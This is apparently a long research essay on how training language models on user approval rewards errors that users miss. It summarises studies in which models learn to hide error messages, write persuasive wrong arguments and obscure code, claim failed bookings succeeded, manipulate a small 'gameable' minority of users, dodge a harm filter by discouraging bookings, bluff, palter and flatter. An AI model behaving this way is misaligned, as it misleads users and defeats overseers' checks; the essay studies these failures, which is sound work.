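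With $\beta = 3$, a policy that starts out guessing half the time would end up guessing 78% of the time at the low detection rate and 40% at the high one. If the right date is worth 1 to users, an admission 0 and a wrong date −1, the average guess is worth −0.6 to them, whether or not anybody notices the mistakes.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a related incentive in benchmarks, which reward lucky guesses. A benchmark with an answer key gives no points for a wrong answer, but users can also reward wrong guesses when they don't notice the error.

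### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. OpenAI points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. User reactions supply such labels only for the errors that users notice.

Whether users report an error depends on how noticeable it is, so statisticians would call the missing reports *missing not at random*. If a fault in the app instead lost half of all complaints at random, the developer would still see conspicuous and subtle errors in the same proportions, and could make up the loss by collecting data for twice as long.

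If the developer collects a million answers instead of a thousand, users report 80,000 conspicuous errors and 5,000 subtle ones, and approve of the other 95,000 answers with subtle errors. A reward model trained on these reactions accurately learns that users approve of a subtly wrong answer 95% of the time. More data makes this estimate more precise, but it remains an estimate of approval rather than correctness.

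The logs also cannot show how common an error is. Five complaints per thousand answers could come from an error that occurs in 100 answers and that 5% of users notice, or from one that occurs in about 6 answers and that 80% notice. A developer who knew that the detection rate was 5% could count each complaint twenty times and get the right total, but would have to learn that rate from outside the logs. For an error that has drawn no complaints, this method would give a total of zero, however often the error occurred.

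More data helps if somebody reads the complaints. Five complaints about time zones are easy to dismiss, but 5,000 could lead an engineer to find the fault and write a test for it. This works because the engineer treats the complaints as evidence of a type of error and ignores the approval of users who missed it.

### When a correction reaches similar errors

Training on the errors that users report can also remove some they miss, because the same weights produce both. This should happen when the errors have a common cause and training changes that cause. Suppose the shop's file labels its order times as UTC. If training on the owner's complaint about the column name teaches the model to inspect files before writing code, the model may also read that label. If the model only learns to use the name "total", or to catch the failure and print some number anyway, the time-zone error remains.

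The model also has to apply what it learns from users who notice an error to its work for users who don't. A programmer might object to the missing time-zone conversion in a similar program, and training on that complaint could improve the next program the model writes for the shop owner. But if the wording of a request reveals whether the user can read code, the model may learn to be careful only with users who can. Training on approval would do little to correct this, since users who can't read code seldom complain about these errors.

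Complaint counts are a poor way to tell whether any of this has happened. Suppose half of the 100 subtle errors in the illustration share a cause with the conspicuous ones, and training removes 80% of them too. Total errors then fall by 61% instead of 42.5%, but complaints fall by 78% instead of 76%, a difference that a developer could easily mistake for noise.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

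*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account of what happens when people judge work they can only partly see. A ChatGPT user, for example, can give a thumbs up without seeing the web pages the model read.

Let $s$ be everything that happens while an agent works, and $o$ the part that the evaluator observes. The *return* $G(s)$ is the total reward the work deserves by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator has a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each course of events that might lie behind the observation, and values the observation at the average return under that belief:

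$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

The evaluator prefers one piece of work to another with probability

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\lambda\,[V(o)-V(o')]\big)$$

where $\lambda$ measures how consistently they choose the one they value more. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same observation, and the developer has unlimited comparisons, it learns the apparent return $G_{\text{obs}}(s) = V(o)$, up to a constant. Training then maximises the average apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the average true return $J$.

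The belief can be any probability distribution, sensible or not. The theory assumes one evaluator with fixed values who does not know which policy produced the work. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly could work out how often it fails without watching it, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people choose less consistently than the formula implies. They regard their assumption of consistent choice as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also leave out cases where the agent tells the evaluator what happened.

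For any course of events, the overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the evaluator errs in the other direction. The paper compares the trained policy with one that is best by the true return:

- *Deceptive inflation* is an increase in both the average overestimation error and the apparent return.
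- *Overjustification* is a decrease in both the average underestimation error and the true return.

Filan, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, interviews one of the paper's authors, who illustrates both deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. It is overjustification if the child carries the broom through the living room to show the parents the cleaning is under way, because this takes longer and interrupts their television watching.

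Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, while the truly best policy is not best by the apparent return, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is an identity that holds for any policy $\pi$, with bars marking averages:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. The right side can be larger only if overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. Rising overestimation together with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and falling underestimation together with a lower $J$ is overjustification. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, which trains directly on pairs of answers. Overjustification cannot occur under the approval formula at the start of this section,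 because its users approve of every right answer.

Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. Emmons describes deception that training finds by trial and error, when people reward behaviour that makes them overrate the work. Filan notes the odd consequence that whether a policy counts as deceptive depends partly on how bad people are at forming beliefs. Somebody might see a robot open the fridge and conclude that it had cleaned the whole house. Emmons replies that the definition makes most sense for behaviour that training has selected. If opening the fridge earned the robot a thumbs up, training would lead to more of it. Filan also suggests that people worried about an AI's mistakes may welcome overjustification, since it keeps them informed.

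### Hidden errors in a terminal log

Lang and colleagues work through two small examples in which an agent runs commands on a computer and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. In one, the agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard error messages by appending `2>/dev/null` to the command. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further $r$ points, because the evaluator dislikes it.

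After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as if the agent had stopped there. Let $p_H$ be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing this log. The evaluator then values the log at $1-p_H(5+r)$ and a visible failure at −4, so training favours hiding errors when

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r=1$, RLHF favors hiding errors unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator considers a hidden failure as likely as an early stop. Installing CUDA with normal logging has a true return of 3.5. Hiding the errors has a true return of 3.0 but an apparent return of 4.5, so RLHF selects it.

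A more suspicious evaluator can also do harm. If installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers and earn 1 point. But stopping there produces a short log, and an evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging has an average return of −2.5, and the evaluator also values it at −2.5 on average. RLHF therefore selects an installation that will probably fail over an honest stop.

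In the other example, the agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work, for another 5. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails. A "verbose" option also records success, but the record is so long that the evaluator would rather not see it. If the installation succeeds half the time and the long record loses 1 point, the default installation has the highest true return, at 3, compared with 2.5 for the verbose one and 1 for stopping after Python.

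RLHF never selects the default installation here. If the evaluator believes there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, the agent does best by skipping NumPy, since it gets partial credit without risking a visible failure. Below 30%, it does best by installing NumPy with the long record.

In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the trained agent switched behaviour where the theory predicted in every case of the CUDA example and in all but four cases of the NumPy example. These are toy problems, so they show how the failures arise but not how often they occur in commercial assistants.

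### When feedback reveals the true reward

A better algorithm might correct for what the evaluator cannot see. Suppose the developer knows the evaluator's belief exactly and has unlimited comparisons. The choices then reveal the value of each observation, up to a constant, but this value is an average over everything that could have happened. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the true return, up to a constant, if and only if

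$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}$$

Here $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains every return function that is a sum of rewards for individual states of the computer, and $\ker\mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the returns that leaves the value of each observation the same. If a nonzero change belongs to both sets, two evaluators with different values could make the same choices, and no algorithm could distinguish them without further assumptions.

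The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and each version is worth 11 points. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, they would make the same choices if success with suppressed messages were worth 21 points and ordinary success were worth 1. An algorithm with a perfect model of the evaluator could therefore learn those values, and the agent would keep hiding errors. The NumPy example meets the condition. The evaluator's choices between other logs determine the value of installing Python and stopping, so the ambiguous log leaves only one unknown value, which the algorithm can calculate from the evaluator's known belief.

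Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four cases where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. It produced the best policy in three, although the true return was still ambiguous in one of those, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

If the feedback does determine the return, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. The belief is hard to obtain, because it differs from person to person and nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex system. The shop owner probably never considered that plausible averages might be calculated with the wrong time zone. If the belief gives that error zero probability, the owner's choices contain no information about how much the error matters.

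The researchers suggest modelling people's expectations only about the features those people care about. They also mention combining judgements that are easy to collect with a few from evaluators who have seen everything, and letting evaluators question the model about what happened.

### Accuracy tests built from complaints

Developers also use complaints to test accuracy. Four recent OpenAI publications report results on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors: *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Two of the four give results for questions in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance as well. The GPT-5.6 system card also has a section on cases that users flagged.

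| New model | Compared with | Flagged conversations | High-stakes questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Prior models | 22.5% fewer hallucinations with web search, 9.6% without | 26.8% fewer with web search, 19.7% without |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, responses 18% less likely to contain an error | — |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, responses with an error 3% less often | — |
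| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |

The two GPT-5.5 figures differ so much because the model makes more claims per response. Suppose an older model makes ten independent claims per answer, each with a 10% chance of being false. About 65% of its answers then contain an error. If a newer model lowers the chance to 7.7% but makes between twelve and thirteen claims, about 63% of its answers still contain an error, so a reader who needs the whole answer to be right gains very little.

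OpenAI says the flagged conversations are meant to capture cases especially prone to hallucination, not to represent typical traffic. A test built from them is useful for checking whether a new model repeats mistakes that bothered users, but it can't include conversations in which nobody noticed an error. In the illustration with 1,000 answers, users flag 80 conspicuous errors and 5 subtle ones, so subtle errors are half of all errors but only 6% of the test. After one round of training, the model would make 76% fewer errors on the flagged prompts but only 42.5% fewer overall.

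Careful grading reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's tests measure false claims in the new answers, so a grader may find mistakes that the user overlooked in a flagged conversation. But the grader never receives the conversations that nobody flagged.

Testing on prompts that an older model got wrong can also make a newer model look better than it is. Suppose two models each answer 20% of prompts incorrectly, and their errors are unrelated. On the prompts that the older model always gets wrong, its failure rate is 100% and the newer model's is only 20%, although the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI took its conversations from users of "prior models", so the size of this effect depends on whether those models include the one used for comparison.

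The high-stakes results are some evidence against the worry that OpenAI's models improve only on errors that users notice. In both launches with results from the two tests, the improvement was larger on the high-stakes questions than on the flagged conversations. But the tests cover different subjects and may differ in difficulty, so they don't isolate the effect of user reports.

Checking a broad sample of ordinary conversations comes closer to measuring unreported errors, because it can count any that the grader recognises. In OpenAI's published chart of factual accuracy on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing enabled, the thinking version of GPT-5 made at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses, compared with 22.0% for the earlier o3 model.

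Readers can interpret these figures only if they know how the developer chose the prompts and graded the answers. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

Tests on flagged conversations can also disagree with tests on representative ones. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on flagged conversations, but saw signs that it fabricated facts more often on representative ChatGPT prompts. The company suspects that its process for removing personal details caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other, and says it will investigate further.

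## Whether training on approval makes errors harder to see

Training on approval leaves unnoticed errors in place because users do not complain about them. A stronger claim is that the training also makes errors harder to notice, so that a user who would have caught the old version's mistake misses the new version's. Suppose the next version of the assistant gives the shop owner a program with the same time-zone error. That alone supports only the weaker claim. But if the program now prints "All times converted" because users gave higher ratings to programs with reassuring messages, the training has also made the error harder to notice.

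Removing conspicuous errors lowers both complaints and the average detection rate, so a fall in either doesn't show that training has made errors harder to see. A better test is to collect a model's responses to questions with known answers before and after training, and have people judge both sets without knowing which is which. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

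### A test with human judges

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward depends on whether an answer is right. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic score that imitates such verdicts. A model that exploits flaws in the training reward may produce nonsense that people reject at a glance. But the researchers suspected that some of the same exploits would also fool people, because the score reproduces people's weaknesses.

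The researchers used two tasks. QuALITY contains reading-comprehension questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. APPS contains difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, first to imitate example solutions and then with reinforcement learning. On QuALITY, they tried two reward models in separate runs: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and a general one trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena. On APPS, a pilot study had found that people checked a program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the training reward gave full marks to any program that passed the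 two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

For the reading task, 35 evaluators hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

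The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that a human judge accepts as right. It rose in all three settings:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Incorrect verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

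Accuracy barely improved in any of them, so the rise in approval did not reflect better answers. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong. QuALITY questions have only two options, so both versions must have picked the same wrong one, and only the argument can explain why more people accepted it after training. On APPS, two wrong programs can contain different bugs, so part of the increase may have come from training removing the obvious ones.

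Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. On QuALITY, more than 70% of evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained version, whichever reward model was used to train it. On APPS, 90% did, but with only ten evaluators that result just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

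### How the wrong answers persuaded people

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and in one argument the model began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler, and the quotations it picked from the passage seemed to support the wrong answer. The evaluator accepted one answer about open-access publishing that contained invented economic statistics, writing, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

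After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces of code that let a reader check one step at a time. The programs also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them.

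In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the fault easy to find. The one written after training passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The training reward can explain this, because a program that passed the two easiest tests got full marks regardless of how it did on the other thirty or so.

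As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on the true reward. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. On QuALITY, people often marked the resulting answers as unsure, because the training had rewarded the right choice regardless of the explanation. Reinforcement learning therefore does not automatically make wrong answers more persuasive, but it did in these experiments when the reward left out much of what makes an answer right.

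Automatic detection did no better than the evaluators. The researchers tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Similar probes had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage its programs, but this probe was barely better than guessing on the programs in this experiment.

### The story the reward model never saw

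The training reward on QuALITY left out more than most readers of the paper would have assumed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR blog track. They had planned to build on the experiment, and they reproduced its pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But their trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it in about 98% of answers. The pre-reinforcement-learning model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

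The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but neither version of the story.

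Under these conditions, the model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check the answer against the story. A model that always picks B is right about half the time, so training could improve only its argument. The critique's main objection is to the word "unintended". Wen and colleagues had presented their result as emerging from standard training, in contrast to earlier experiments with rewards designed to go wrong. A developer who found these faults in a real training run would fix them.

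Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions these limits. That is slightly too strong, because a list of training data in the appendix leaves the story out of the reward models' inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive the story's opening, so a reader could hardly have worked out what happened.

They then reran the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

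To separate the effects, they kept the newer model and the added reasoning but restored the original inputs, with a shortened story for the policy and none for the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story clearly accounts for most of the improvement. But even with these inputs, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which contradicts the claim in the post's summary that the missing text entirely explains the original reward hacking. The newer model or the added reasoning must also have made a difference, and no further run separated those two.

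### The authors' reply and the limits of the rerun

Wen and colleagues defend the missing story as part of the design. They argue that people with only a few minutes can't check a long article either, and that the judges in earlier research also worked without the full text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, which the reward model lacked. On the shortened stories, Wen and colleagues reply that popular training software commonly truncates its inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same limits.

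The defence of the reward model has some merit, because a shop owner who rates a program without being able to read it is in much the same position. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn little about time zones, and Lang and colleagues' theory of partly informed evaluators predicts trouble in this case. Cutting the story the policy sees is harder to defend, because it doesn't represent any human limitation. It takes away the model's chance to earn approval by being right, which is the main alternative to earning it by persuasion.

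The QuALITY results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. When neither the model nor its reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training produces arguments that mislead people, even when they have three minutes to check the source. This is still a finding about people, because the arguments were trained only to convince an automatic scorer.

The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did only small exploratory checks on this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Most problem descriptions were complete, and the reward had a real but weak connection to correctness, like approval from a reviewer who runs only a couple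 of easy examples.

The critique reran one of the three settings and showed that the training reward and accuracy can rise together. In the corrected run, 28% of answers were still wrong. The critique had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

Even if those errors had become as persuasive as in the original experiment, users might have been better off. Suppose the false positive rate had again risen from 46.7% to 70.2% while the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. People would then have accepted a wrong answer in 20% of all cases, down from 24%. Users can therefore miss fewer errors overall even when each error is harder to see, provided the model's accuracy improves enough.

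### Training on simulated users

Both sides of this dispute concern rewards that stand in for hired evaluators or anonymous voters. A user's own rating may be easier to exploit, because the conversation reveals who is giving it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users. Carroll also worked on the critique.

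They built four kinds of conversation in which a harmful or misleading answer could earn approval:

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket or table | No mention of a technical error | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
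| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

In each round of training, the model held conversations, a simulated user scored them, and the researchers selected those with the highest and lowest scores. They then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make the highly rated answers more likely and the poorly rated ones less likely. KTO needs only answers individually labeled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback better than methods that compare two answers to the same prompt. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round.

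The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

The booking conversations are most like the shop owner's problem, because the user could not see that the booking had failed. Reporting the error usually got a poor rating, and claiming success got a good one. In the other conversations, the damage came mainly from encouragement, agreement or one-sided advice, and an observer could often recognise it from the text.

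### Singling out two percent of users

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would reward encouragement of a harmful habit. They therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded such encouragement, and others, who preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, such as age, job and character. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

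When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Telling the two groups apart earned the highest reward, because encouraging everyone would have lost approval from the 98% and advising everyone well would have lost it from the 2%. The effect persisted when the researchers distinguished the groups by something other than notes calling the user gullible.

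This gives some experimental support to a worry from the previous section, that a model might learn to be careful only with users who can catch its mistakes. This selectivity also makes the harmful behaviour hard to detect. Even when every user was gameable, training often left scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language unchanged. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful answers.

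### Safeguards that moved the problem

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from established safety datasets into every round of training. These examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. But they improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

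The other remedy was to filter the conversations before training, using GPT-4o-mini to reject any in which the assistant's behaviour looked harmful. The researchers tried several versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently the best.

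In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travellers discover a false confirmation when they reach the airport, but those who are persuaded to stay at home may never learn that the booking system had failed. Cursor's Composer similarly avoided a penalty by asking questions instead of making risky edits.

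This is the study's clearest example of training that made a fault harder to see. The filter served the same function as a more observant user. It removed the lies it detected, but anything it missed could still be rewarded with approval, so training favoured subtler behaviour. GPT-4o-mini usually detected harm in the therapy and political conversations but often missed it in the booking and advice ones.

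### What simulated users cannot establish

A language model told to reward encouragement will do so reliably, so the experiments show the effect of training on such feedback, but not how often real people give it. The researchers chose the four situations because they expected problems in them, and they acknowledge that some assumptions are unrealistic, such as risky experiments that always turn out to be enjoyable. They decided against using real people because repeated deployment would be expensive and possibly unethical.

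Williams and colleagues answer that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. But those users must also rate answers often enough for training to pick up the pattern. In the simulation, every conversation received a score, whereas programmers at Google rated only 0.6% of turns. If 2% of users were susceptible and rated at that rate, they would rate only 12 turns in 100,000. A small product's model might never learn the pattern from so few examples. A service with 100 million turns would have 12,000 of them, and a developer that infers satisfaction from users' messages would have many more.

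The simulated users also had no chance to discover errors after the conversation ended. A real customer eventually finds out that there is no booking, complains, and may warn other people. Training on immediate ratings leaves out this later evidence, but a company that receives refund requests would probably notice the problem.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, so they cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support. They reasoned that hired evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, so an effect on evaluators would be a conservative estimate of the effect on users. Carroll later helped find faults in the study by Wen and colleagues, and those faults weaken this argument too.

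### Shoppers who learn what they bought

A later experiment did use real people as users. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot could see the table of product features, so the shopper had to ask about them. During training, a larger language model played the shopper and compared conversations. In one condition it judged them immediately, and in the other it first learned whether the purchase met the shopper's requirement.

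The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service once after making their decision, and again after buyers had learned what they had bought:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
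| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision is −1 if the product lacks the required feature, 0 if the shopper buys nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. On average, shoppers who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better to buy nothing. Before they saw the outcome, however, they rated it as highly as the other chatbot. A developer comparing the chatbots by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

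The study had no group using the untrained model, so it can't show that training on immediate ratings made the chatbot more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides part of that comparison, using the same trained models and automatic grading. When the product lacked the feature, the share of answers claiming it was there rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% after. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

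Under these conditions, the previous section's formula favors bluffing. The simulated shopper could not detect a false claim before giving a rating, so the detection rate was zero and a confident "yes" was safe whatever the table contained.

The researchers also measured what the model treated as true by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to each option. These probabilities changed much less than its claims did. They interpreted this to mean that training had left the model's information about the products largely intact but weakened the connection between what it represented as true and what it told the shopper. If so, giving the model more knowledge would not fix the problem.

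Training also increased *paltering*, the use of true statements to give a false impression, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risks. A fact-checker would find nothing false in such an answer. The associated loss in the value of the shopper's decision also grew, from 0.49 to 0.89. However, identifying paltering is partly a matter of opinion, and the people who checked the automatic grader agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

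The effect was much weaker outside the shopping conversations. Paltering rose by 57.8% in those conversations, but by only 7.9% in a broader set of consultations and 4.1% on political questions. On a separate group of hallucination tests, the average score of the model trained on immediate ratings fell only from 0.44 to 0.43.

### Annotators and users compared

Limited evidence suggests that training on annotator feedback makes errors harder to see. It comes mainly from the study by Wen and colleagues, whose strongest remaining result is based on ten students judging programs written by one small model. Nobody appears to have repeated the part with human judges, either as originally designed or with its faults corrected.

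The effect may be weaker with annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is an annotator who writes the prompts and holds the conversation, because those messages reveal something about that person. Developers can also give annotators the source text, more time and instructions on what to check.

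In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare texts, then secretly swapped some of their recorded preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the training labels to halve the reward signal, while the usual accuracy measure for reward models hardly changed. Scattered mistakes mostly weaken the signal, but mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer, such as confident arguments with statistics, teach the model to produce it. Wu's experiments did not test for this effect.

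The case is stronger for user feedback. Two groups of researchers, using different tasks and algorithms, trained models on the approval of simulated users who could not see the relevant facts, and both groups' models misled those users. The shopping study also showed that real people gave the misleading chatbot good ratings until they learned the outcome. No published experiment has trained a model on real users' ratings and measured how many of its errors users miss before and after training.

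In commercial products, training on real users' reactions contributed to the goodbyes of Meta's chatbot, Composer's avoidance of edits and GPT-4o's flattery. But people at the companies or among the public could see these faults once they looked, so these cases provide little evidence about errors that training has made harder to see.

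## Why user feedback rewards agreement

Suppose the shop owner had wrongly said in the request that the order times were in California time. One version of the assistant believes this and leaves the times unchanged. Another checks the file's label, explains that the times are in UTC, and converts them. The owner is likely to approve the wrong program and report the correct one as an error.

A false belief among users is worse for training than an error they don't notice. If users can't tell two programs apart, their reactions don't change the odds between them, but users with a false belief approve more often of the program that fits it. Suppose owners with this belief approve of unconverted times in 95% of cases and of converted times in 40%. If the approval rate is the reward, training with $\beta = 3$ multiplies the odds of the wrong program against the right one by $e^{3 \times 0.55}$,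 or about 5.2.

More careful checking can make the problem worse, because an owner who reads the answer closely will notice the conversion and object to it, while one who skims might miss it. The correct program then gets a good rating only if the explanation changes the owner's mind, for example by quoting the label in the file.

### False beliefs and the wish for praise

People also rate answers highly because they enjoy praise or support. Someone who asks for comments on a short story may give a thumbs up to "This is brilliant" while suspecting that it isn't. The shop owner, in contrast, is trying to judge whether the program's averages are correct, and would change the rating after seeing evidence about the time zone. The writer might still prefer praise even after reading a fair review. Both kinds of approval encourage sycophancy, and a thumbs up doesn't show which kind it is.

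Agreeing with a user is often right, so a high rate of agreement isn't a fault in itself. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore measure *inappropriate agreement* in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

### Early evidence from human comparisons

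Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether people who compare answers prefer the ones that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the human choice from these features:

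$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $y$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $y'$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly that feature predicts the choice. The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic trained on the same data.

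Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer won, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared convincing answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the bias, because the bare corrections gave no details and the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score with a similar reward model. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest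 misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

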